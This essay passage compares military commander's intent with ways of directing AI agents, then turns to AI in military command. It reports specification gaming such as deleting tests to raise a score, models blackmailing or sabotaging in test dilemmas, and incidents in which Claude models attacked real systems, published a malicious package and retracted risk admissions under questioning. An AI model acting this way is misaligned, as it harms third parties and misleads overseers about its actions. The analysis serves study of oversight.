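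Klein sorted the contents of 35 statements of intent into seven kinds of information: the higher-level purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the key decisions, the results to avoid, and the constraints. Of these statements, 34 included the desired outcome, but only five included a result to avoid.

Shattuck gives the example of a brigade commander who was proud of his intent statements. One of them opened with a clear purpose, to protect the corps's rear and the build-up of the forces that would follow. Most of the rest assigned tasks. Light infantry would infiltrate to a named hill, a task force would fix the enemy's advance guard and envelop it, and artillery, aircraft and mines would push the enemy into the southern approach. When one of his battalion commanders later asked what his unit was really supposed to do, the brigade commander lost patience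 and told him which task came first, and that another task force would not get through if he failed at it. That answer would have guided the battalion far better than the written statement.

Shattuck and Woods object that a detailed method lays out a single path, perhaps with a few planned detours, and so doesn't help with unforeseen obstacles. They want the intent statement to mark the boundaries of acceptable solutions instead.

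Officers include method partly out of carelessness, but also because doctrine and training have called for it. Australian doctrine, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), defines intent as an expression of "purpose, method and end state", and American schools once taught the same formula. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, an American captain, Joel Dotterer, described company commanders at a training centre who gave such lengthy guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to tell where the intent stopped and the plan began. The British may be no better in practice, despite their good answers in Stewart's surveys. According to a 2021 Wavell Room article based on staff exercises across the British field army, junior officers looking for a summary of the plan find a list of effects and objectives instead.

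In *Initiative and Intent* (1997), Ryan defends some of this material. He separates intent, the broad aim of an operation, from intentions, the plan for achieving it, and blames much of the confusion between them on American manuals that had used the words interchangeably since 1905. A subordinate needs both, because they help with different surprises. If the bridge is down but the rest of the plan still holds, the captain needs to know the intentions, including who else is using the ford. If the enemy has already taken the mill and the plan no longer holds, only the intent is useful. Ryan's distinction suggests keeping the method in the order but outside the intent paragraph.

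Rolls, a Canadian lieutenant colonel, would abolish the commander's intent paragraph. He wants the mission statement and every task to include a clear purpose, so that a company knows what to seize and whom that will help. Canadian pamphlets of 1939 and 1949 had only a short paragraph headed "Intention" instead, which later became the mission statement. The Canadian format still had no separate statement of intent in 1991, but by 2007 doctrine required one.

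Attaching a purpose to every task is a good idea, and if the separate intent paragraph only repeats what is already there, dropping it would shorten orders. Rolls overstates the history when he says that separate statements of intent had no precedent in Allied doctrine before the 1990s, since the American manual defined commander's intent in 1986. He also cites Shattuck's 34 percent as support, but the successful officers in that experiment were the ones who referred to the intent statement. Perhaps good officers read the whole order more carefully. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think removing the paragraph would have helped the others.

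In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, Hayne, Troup and Li gave each team in a computer game one of two intent statements. They found that the wording changed how well the teams worked together, though a team could work well together without understanding the commander.

### What commanders leave unsaid

The example order at the river ends by saying that the commander wants the battalion across by noon "without a fight on its flank". Two commanders could write that sentence and still want the captain to act differently if enemy vehicles stopped on the valley road, well short of the mill. One would want him to hit them at once, while they're standing still. The other would want him to leave them alone, because shooting would start the fight the order was meant to avoid.

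The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann call the words of an order explicit intent and the expectations behind them implicit intent. Those expectations come from habit, experience, values and military custom. Pigeau and McCann compare the two kinds of intent to an iceberg, with explicit intent above the water. A short order works only if subordinates already share most of the implicit intent.

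Implicit intent is hard to measure, but an experiment with a multinational headquarters came close. Stewart describes it in a chapter of *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley. Andrew Leggatt gave more than 100 staff in several countries short statements about what their commander wanted and asked whether each was true. Among the English-speaking sites, distance from the commander made no difference to how well staff did. Staff at the other sites did worse but were just as confident, so they probably didn't know they had misunderstood.

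The teams that worked most directly with the commander did better because they were better at spotting false statements. Stewart suggests that this reflects their grasp of implicit intent, since commanders seldom write down what they don't want and people have to learn it from knowing them.

Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* studied the same experiment and, by Stewart's account, found that participants classified 70 percent of the statements correctly. If half the statements were true, guessing would get about half of them right, so people who knew only 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 70 percent. Farrell's colleagues generally thought that the statements tested little implicit intent, so the score may also overstate how well participants understood the intent.

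Better networks don't seem to solve this. In an American and Singaporean experiment that Stewart's review also covers, one group had basic command tools and another had more sophisticated tools that worked together. The researchers expected the second group to understand the commander's intent better, but it did significantly worse. The researchers offered several possible reasons but could not settle on one. A staff with more to look at may pay less attention to what the commander said.

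Time spent together ought to help officers understand implicit intent, and the Prussians relied on this. Shattuck's company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, yet those who had served longer didn't appear to match them more often. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Months in the same unit also don't guarantee many conversations about tactics. Nelson had many with his captains, and the staff closest to Leggatt's commander probably did with him too.

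### Finding misunderstandings beforehand

Armies already use backbriefs to check that subordinates have understood. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes a similar confirmation briefing and adds that such briefings build trust between commanders and subordinates.

These briefings are worth having, but Shattuck's company commanders had also briefed their orders back, and most still failed to match. A captain can repeat the intent word for word, present a good plan for the stone bridge, and still have a different idea from the commander about what to do if the bridge is gone.

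Shattuck's remedy is to rehearse unexpected situations, which requires only an order, a camera and a television. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five scenarios in which the plan has failed, or succeeded too easily, but the intent still holds. The commander records on video what he would expect each company to do and why. The company commanders separately record their own answers and reasons, and then everyone watches the tapes together. The reasons matter more than the answers because they can show that two officers use a term differently or that one of them won't move without another report.

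Stewart's criticism applies here too, because officers could learn to imitate their commander instead of thinking within the limits he sets. A commander can reduce that risk by saying which other answers he would have accepted. He should also compare each subordinate's answers with his own, not just with those of the other subordinates. In an Australian exercise, the researcher Peter Murphy asked officers to rank four possible reactions to an event by how well they fitted the commander's intent. In one case, three subordinate commanders agreed closely with each other but all differed from their superior, a problem they would have missed if they had only checked among themselves.

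British researchers built a classroom version called ComITT, in which up to four trainees write orders, receive news that changes the situation, and revise the orders. Before and after the news, they answer questions about the commander's priorities and say how confident they are that their teammates read the intent the same way. A trainer compares the answers and leads the discussion. Early users liked it, but the prototype could not score whether anyone's understanding had improved.

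Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, did try to measure improvement. They designed a pocket-sized folding card that helps a company commander invent a scenario and ask "what if" questions about it. Subordinates explain what they would do and why, and the commander explains how that fits his intent. The scenarios needn't involve combat. In the sample, a soldier home on leave sees a comrade's wife flirting in a bar and asks whether to tell her husband.

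The study covered 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some came from regular units and worked with their own commanders where possible. The others were captains on a course, and the researchers grouped them at random under a leader for the day. After about 25 minutes of instruction, each team discussed a tactical and a social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Questionnaires filled in before and after measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's, how well the team got on, and how committed it was to its task. All three scores rose significantly, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. Their ratings of the training were only mildly positive, at about 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5.

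An hour spent discussing what the leader wants probably brings people's answers closer together, especially when some of them have only just met. But Orvis and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the card from that of an hour's conversation on any subject, or of answering the same questions twice. They were also testing their own product. And they never gave the teams a tactical surprise afterwards, so nobody knows whether talking through one problem, such as a broken bridge, would have helped a captain handle a different one, such as a minefield.

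## Directing AI agents by intent or by detailed specification

A manager who hands work to an AI agent has much the same choice as the battalion commander at the river. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction. The most familiar agents write and repair software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Users can tell the agent exactly what to do, give it a number to improve, or explain their goal and let it choose the method.

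### One task written three ways

Suppose an online shop runs 600 automated tests on every change to its software before releasing it. The tests take 40 minutes, so urgent repairs reach customers late, and a manager asks an agent to speed them up. As a step-by-step script, the request might read:

> Open the test settings. Divide the tests into four equal groups. Set the groups to run at the same time. Run everything once, save the settings and stop.

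As a score to maximize, it might read:

> Make the tests finish as fast as possible. Your score is the number of minutes you save. It counts only if no test fails.

As a purpose with limits, it might read:

> Urgent repairs wait 40 minutes for the tests, and customers can't pay in the meantime. Get the wait under 15 minutes. The tests must still catch every fault they catch now. Don't change the payment code, and ask me before you remove or weaken a test.

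The manager doesn't know that 30 of the tests write to the same test database. These tests pass when they run one after another, but when they run at the same time they overwrite each other's records and fail at random.

An agent with the script makes the four groups and runs them once. If everything passes by luck, it saves the settings and stops. The next morning, tests start failing for no visible reason, and the programmers can't tell whether the shop is broken or the failures are false alarms. If a test fails on the first run, the script doesn't cover the case, and the agent has to stop or guess, like the captain who reached the collapsed bridge with a detailed order.

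An agent given the score can delete the 30 troublesome tests, because a deleted test can't fail. It can also delete the slow ones, and deleting all 600 would earn the full 40 minutes. Deleting tests this way is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. A specification is a goal written out in advance as instructions, rules or a score.

An agent that knows the purpose can put all 30 tests into one group, where they never run at the same time, and finish in about ten minutes. The request still leaves gaps, since two good programmers could disagree about whether replacing the practice database with made-up data would weaken a test. Its last sentence also consists of rules, so the request isn't pure intent.

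### Why written goals leave things out

The manager could forbid the agent to delete tests, but the agent could then rewrite each test so that it always passes, and the manager would have to forbid that too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for reasons that economists and lawyers already know from contracts.

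A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. People don't write complete contracts because they can't foresee everything and because thinking through rare cases takes more effort than it seems worth. Some conditions are also impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap to fill when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side meant it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

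Developers face the same problems when they design a reward, the score that an AI system learns to increase during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for earning points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle through the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Contracts between people mostly work despite their gaps, because law, custom and reputation fill them. If a worker is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A general penalty for side effects doesn't solve this, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase.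 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI system needs some way to consult the norms that surround a task.

Language models have changed part of this problem since 2018. They learn from so much human writing that a modern agent can usually explain why nobody should knock over the vase or delete the tests. It may still do either if the task creates pressure to, so the gap between what an agent can explain and what it does matters more than whether it knows the norms.

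Adding more measurements can make the problem worse. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what isn't, as when a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results. Sometimes it is best to reward the measurable part weakly or not at all. A score for speed is risky even with several rules attached, because the manager can count minutes more easily than the faults that the tests would have caught.

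### How a score can destroy what it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the damage that can result from leaving something out of a robot's objective. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's score counts only some of them. Each feature has a minimum, and all of them compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's work ever settles down, every feature missing from the score ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that feature a little more and use the freed resources to improve one that is scored.

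Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The real value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose both start at 2, the system raises them equally at the expense of the other two, and none of the four can fall below zero.

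| Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the real value rise together, so the designers would conclude from early results that they had chosen well. After the second row, the real value falls while the score keeps improving. Gaining the last 1 percent of the score reduces the remaining real value by about 12 percent.

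In this version the loss stops at zero. If an omitted feature can get much worse than that, the real value can fall without limit. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that the robot never stops optimizing. A coding agent that works for an hour might never get past the second row. But it can delete 600 tests with one command, so a short job is safe only if the harmful shortcuts take a long time.

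Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave everything outside the score as it was, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when the list of features is unknown, but a good limit protects one of them, as when the manager required the tests to catch the same faults as before. The second is to let the person revise the score regularly, so that it always counts what she currently cares about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. If the robot might waste something, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

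A score can also go wrong by rewarding a step along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theory paper, shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep an agent from ever reaching the real one. Suppose finishing a job earns 100 points but the next chance to finish comes about 100 steps later, while standing at the halfway point earns 5 points a step. Finishing averages about 1 point a step, so the agent earns more by staying at the halfway point forever. Similarly, a coding agent that gets a few points for every test it writes is likely to write too many tests.

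### The case for stating intent

If nobody can write a complete specification, the agent needs some guidance for the situations it leaves out. Partly for this reason, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

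The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style but kept a chain of command, in which the company sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. Similarly, a captain works within the intent of both the battalion and the brigade.

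OpenAI's Model Spec limits how far models may act on their guesses about what a person wants. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes purely literal obedience but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. When a request is unclear, the model should ask or offer a safer alternative, which gives the user something like a backbrief.

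Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast with the Model Spec, since the constitution emphasizes character and virtue while the Spec remains a set of principles and rules of action. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Shattuck's rehearsals for company commanders avoided that weakness by using situations in which the plan had already failed.

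Anthropic has tested whether explaining principles to a model works better than showing it correct behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took actions of this kind in 22 percent of trials. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material.

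| Training material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the material below | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts properly | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 3% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test barely helped. Examples that included reasons helped a great deal, and so did conversations in which the AI advised people but faced no dilemma of its own and took no action. The advice set contained only 3 million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, but matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved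 the test result but not the results of such broader checks.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. In the final revision, Claude consulted the relevant part of the constitution as it rewrote each piece of advice. Without that step the advice was almost useless, so the benefit seems to come from careful reasoning in the examples, whatever their format. German instructors relied on a similar idea when they asked students to explain their reasoning.

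In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the material wasn't aimed at blackmail. This is good evidence that principles can carry over to unfamiliar situations. It is only indirect evidence for directing an agent by intent, because the tests measured whether a model would refuse to do something plainly wrong, not whether it could work out what a manager wanted from 600 tests. The experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game a reward in training that encourages it.

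Alignment training can also have much narrower effects. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released to the public, on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, Kutasov and colleagues report, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

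### The case for detail

People can check whether an agent has followed a rule. A short program can count the tests before and after the agent's work and compare the payment code line by line, but it can't tell whether the agent did what the manager meant. Written rules also let outsiders see what a company is asking for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that a core reason for the Spec is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

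Checking gets harder as the guidance gets broader. OpenAI's alignment blog has reported scores for its models' compliance with the Spec, and the later GPT-5 models reached the mid-to-high 80s. These scores predate the October revision and depend on which cases OpenAI chose, so they don't mean that the models misbehave in one conversation out of seven. They are still too low to justify giving an agent access to a payment system with only good principles to guide it.

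An agent can also go wrong while sincerely trying to follow the intent, because it misunderstands its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional company's computers. The exercise prescribed no method, as Anthropic had explained in its first report that July. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

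Those instructions were as brief as a mission order, but they gave a target without a larger purpose, didn't name the systems that were in bounds, and contained a false statement about the surroundings. The incidents therefore resemble the unbounded score more than the purpose with limits, and they can't show that directing by intent fails when someone states the intent properly.

They do show how badly an agent can handle evidence that its orders rest on a mistake. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, published a malicious package in a public software library. The library removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model kept calling all this a simulation in the reasoning it wrote between actions. Anthropic later showed the same pieces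 of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. The commanders who misread their video in Operation Anaconda made a similar mistake.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with small changes. At one point, adding technical signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. After reading a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

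A direct reminder of the limits also worked, but not for long. Anthropic inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. When the model had just received this message, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. That fell to 55 percent after one more turn of its own activity and 40 percent after three. With no reminder it never stopped. The replays started after the model had been pursuing its plan for some time, so a limit given at the beginning of a fresh task might last longer. Even so, a manager who cares about a limit should enforce it in software or repeat it just before each risky step.

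In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was part of the task, because the company had the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. One sentence naming the permitted systems might have prevented the incident.

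These failures were rare. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But training in good general principles evidently didn't prevent Opus 4.7 from making a bad inference about one company's name. Anthropic says it had used the training methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which should include Opus 4.7.

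A rule in OpenAI's new Spec would have helped. It requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why the rule doesn't cover all effects. It is still a sensible detail to include in a document about intent, because the model no longer has to judge whether its surroundings are real.

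### How an agent differs from a soldier

Mission command depends on years of shared background, which an agent lacks. It has learned from more writing about software than any programmer could read, but it may not know things everyone in the office remembers, such as that the shop lost its largest customer last year after someone removed a test. In Shattuck's experiment, even officers who had served together matched their commander's wishes in only a third to a half of cases, so a manager should write down far more for an agent than for a colleague. The agent can at least read the office's old records in minutes.

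An agent may also have only partly absorbed its developer's guidance. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. In a version of the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the AI in the story had a different name. An army would have a comparable problem if its officers followed doctrine only when addressed by rank.

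Honest reporting is a more serious difference. A commander who delegates relies on subordinates to report trouble, and soldiers sometimes slant their reports to please a superior. Mythos 5 did something that looks similar. When Anthropic paused the replayed run and asked whether its actions might do real harm, it said they might in 13 percent of answers, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

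A manager can read an agent's complete record of actions and much of its written reasoning, which no colonel can do with a captain. The record of actions is the safer guide. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and it later regretted relying on those statements. One of its automatic monitors would have made the same mistake, because it judged from Mythos 5's reasoning that no real harm was possible. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide their actions.

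Accountability also differs between officers and AI agents. The Prussian officer who departed from an order took full responsibility, and he had a career and a reputation to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that such penalties, along with guilt and shame, help people fill the gaps in contracts sensibly. Dismissal does not matter to an agent as it does to a captain. Responsibility stays with people, and it can be hard to divide. In the 2026 incidents, an outside partner built the exercises, a configuration error connected them to the internet, and Anthropic had trained the models and was running the tests.

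Close supervision may do less damage to an AI agent than to a captain. A captain whose colonel keeps interfering loses practice and confidence, but a manager can correct a coding agent all day and start the next job with a copy of the original agent. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Aghion and Tirole's model to suggest that a strategic AI might also learn less about its surroundings if it expected people to overrule it, though they call this speculative.

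Using identical copies of an agent adds a risk that they will all make the same mistake at once. If 100 captains each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading an order, the chance that six or more misread it is about one in 2,000. If 100 copies of an agent all read it the same way, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of one exercise all attacked the same wrong company. Four human testers might also have been misled by the shared name, and copies don't always act alike, as the replays of Mythos 5 show. But an army gets some protection from the variety of its officers, and a company running thousands of copies has much less of it.

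The same similarity makes rehearsal fast. Shattuck needed weeks to test 16 officers. A company can put an agent through 300 surprises overnight, and if it makes no mistakes, its true error rate on surprises of that kind is probably below 1 percent. But it is hard to choose the right kind of surprise. Anthropic had no warning from its rehearsals because none of them had included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within bounds.

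### Which tasks suit which method

The old argument from delay is weak for most office work, because a coding agent can usually reach its manager and no enemy benefits while it waits. The argument from overload is much stronger. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run, and a person would have needed more than 31 hours to check each one for a minute, so somebody has to choose which actions are worth asking about.

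Suppose the agent has probability *p* of having understood the manager correctly, a mistake would cost *L*, and asking would cost *q*. It should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*.

Suppose *p* = 0.95 and a question takes ten minutes of the manager's time. If the agent might wrongly delete a test that would take an hour to restore, the expected loss is three minutes, so it should carry on. If it might wrongly delete customer records that would take 200 hours to rebuild, the expected loss is ten hours, so it should ask.

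The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. At one point in the replayed run, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. An agent that adjusts its estimates to suit its plan will ask too rarely. A fixed rule is better for irreversible actions, since it applies whatever the agent estimates.

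A script suits short, familiar jobs in which every step matters and conditions rarely change, such as restoring a backup or paying monthly wages. It should include an instruction for the agent to stop and report if any step fails.

A score works well when it captures nearly everything that matters and the agent can't tamper with the measurement. Two good examples are speeding up a calculation without changing its output and searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The shop's tests don't meet the second condition, because the agent can edit them to change its score.

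Giving an agent a purpose and limits works well for long, varied jobs where surprises are likely and mistakes are easy to reverse, such as tracing a fault or reorganizing a slow set of tests. The manager should state the purpose fully, name the systems the agent may touch, and use software to enforce the most important limits.

Many jobs need more than one method, as the river crossing did. The manager at the shop could let the agent decide how to reorganize a copy of the tests, then plant 50 known faults in the software and check that the reorganized tests catch every fault the originals caught. Once the manager approves the new settings, a fixed script could install them. Under American doctrine, a subordinate who is unsure whether to act or call first should act. But an agent with the same doubt should check with its manager first if the action is irreversible and the manager is only a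 message away.

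## AI systems in the military chain of command

Armed forces have to settle beforehand who decides what a machine does when it meets a situation its orders don't cover, because a drone with jammed communications can't wait for an answer the way an office AI agent usually can. They are using AI in headquarters to summarize reports and draft plans, which could let one commander direct many more units and machines. They are also putting it in weapons, where it helps drones navigate and recognize targets and could let a unit, or a single drone, carry on without a commander.

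### Does AI centralize command?

Armies need large staffs because no commander can read every report. Software that reads them removes much of that limit. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which an AI system drew up alternative plans for a commander to choose from. The system took less than a minute, and its plans scored 97 percent for viability, given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and their plans scored 48 percent.

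The comparison favours the software because its vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets and converted the written reports beforehand, which a headquarters under attack may have nobody free to do. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to finish it. Even so, a headquarters that can plan in a few minutes has a better case for keeping decisions it would once have delegated.

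In the earlier example of the company holding a road, delegating the choice of when to leave led to a loss of 4, while central control led to a loss of 3.5 with a working link and 9.5 without one. Suppose software cuts the commander's uncertainty from 3 to 1 and the loss from delay from 0.5 to 0.1. With a working link, the loss under central control falls to 1.1, and the commander should keep the decision unless the link fails more than about one time in three, compared with one in twelve before. These figures are invented, but with any similar figures, better software at headquarters makes central control more valuable, and jamming removes that gain.

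Richards and Arrington want to use the software to shrink headquarters, which could then disperse and give off fewer signals. Small staffs have so far pushed armies toward delegation, but a small staff with software to read the reports could supervise many units closely. Smaller headquarters would also make the force less resilient, since a headquarters that loses its network or a section chief during a crisis needs other people who can do the work.

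*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the opposite pressure, toward letting machines act without an operator. Today's drones, ground robots and unmanned boats depend on a continuous link to an operator, and jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. A strike with one first-person-view drone also typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. A drone that could complete the strike alone would need fewer people and could keep working when jammed.

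When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the decision passes to the drone only if the drone can make it. Otherwise the drone crashes or drifts off, and the decision falls to the nearest soldier, who may have only a rifle to carry it out.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, a journal article, predicts that AI will create pressure both to centralize and to decentralize command. A seemingly complete picture of the battlefield may tempt senior officers to manage every tactical action, while cyberattacks and jamming make AI more useful at the front. The French Army has already observed that some centralizing digital tools slow or discourage subordinates' initiative. The article expresses hope that the Western tradition of delegation will turn AI into a tool for subordinates. That seems optimistic, because the same tradition did little to stop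 commanders from using drone video to intervene.

The same article also warns that junior leaders short of time will tend to accept whatever the software recommends. If every captain's tablet runs the same program and a central office chooses its settings, the captains keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but much of the real authority moves to that office, even if no general is monitoring their decisions.

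### What armed forces have fielded

Much of the debate concerns machines that don't yet exist. CSIS judges that nobody has fielded a drone that can pursue a given goal entirely on its own, from planning a route without GPS to choosing how to strike. Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. The CSIS paper later refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems", so it's hard to tell how much the V2U does without an operator.

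| System | Status | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | In regular use | Combines reports, video and drone positions on one map | Commanders and crews |
| Target recognition and navigation aids (Ukraine) | In regular use | Help a drone identify objects and hold its course | Usually a commander, who orders the attack |
| V2U drone (Russia) | In use | Comes closest to full autonomy | Possibly the drone |
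| Agent Network (United States) | Launched June 2026 | Turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds | People select the targets |
| Nellis planning software (United States) | Two-week trial | Drafts alternative plans | Planners finish them and a commander chooses |

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew as front-line units asked for more. CSIS contrasts this with American programs, including the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, that start from a grand concept at the top. Designing software for soldiers probably helps ensure they will use it, but it doesn't stop generals from using it too. Ukrainian officers complained about control from the very top while Delta was in service.

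The people who select targets may also have very little time to think. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) cites a figure of more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran in 38 days, which officers planned with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. That averages about 340 strikes a day, or one every four minutes. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

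One commander could not seriously review a strike every four minutes, day and night, but fifteen officers working twelve-hour shifts could spend half an hour on each strike. The volume alone therefore doesn't remove people from the decision, but a headquarters must either divide the approvals among several officers or approve strikes without serious review.

Lacey predicts that any force that keeps people "in the loop", approving each action, or even "on the loop", watching and able to stop it, will lose the decisive early battles. The prediction assumes AI that matches people at every cognitive task. It is most convincing for missile defence, where the Navy already has software that can match weapons to targets. It is much less convincing for a planned strike on a bridge, because someone has time to check the map first.

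### The case for commanding agents as subordinates

If machines will act too fast or too far away for anyone to direct them, people have to exercise their judgment beforehand, as commanders already do when they write a mission order. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, propose that a soldier could give a commander's intent to a swarm of drones. The soldier would state the objective, its wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would return a statistical assessment of how well the means fit the end and how likely the mission was to succeed given the state of the force.

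This works only if the software and the soldier share what Jensen and Kwon call contextual reference points. Officers get theirs from wargames, visits to old battlefields and map exercises like those Prussian officers did with their seniors. Jensen and Kwon propose that the Army record the decisions soldiers make in such exercises and train the software on the same cases.

The proposal is sensible but untested, and its opening scene is set in 2028. The recordings would also need to include the options officers rejected and their reasons, since written orders seldom cover what a commander doesn't want. A machine given only the chosen plans would miss that part of the commander's intent.

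Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon should organize AI agents in units under human commanders. His main evidence is his own system of dozens of agents, which run on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis in his basement and try to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. He has directed them by intent since 2023, and they keep working when nobody can reach him.

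Nichols would qualify agents on real tasks, much as soldiers qualify for particular missions, instead of relying on one overall score. The usual score comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. That estimate rose from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours in 2026. But one of the strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts and then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who knew only the overall score might give the model the wrong job.

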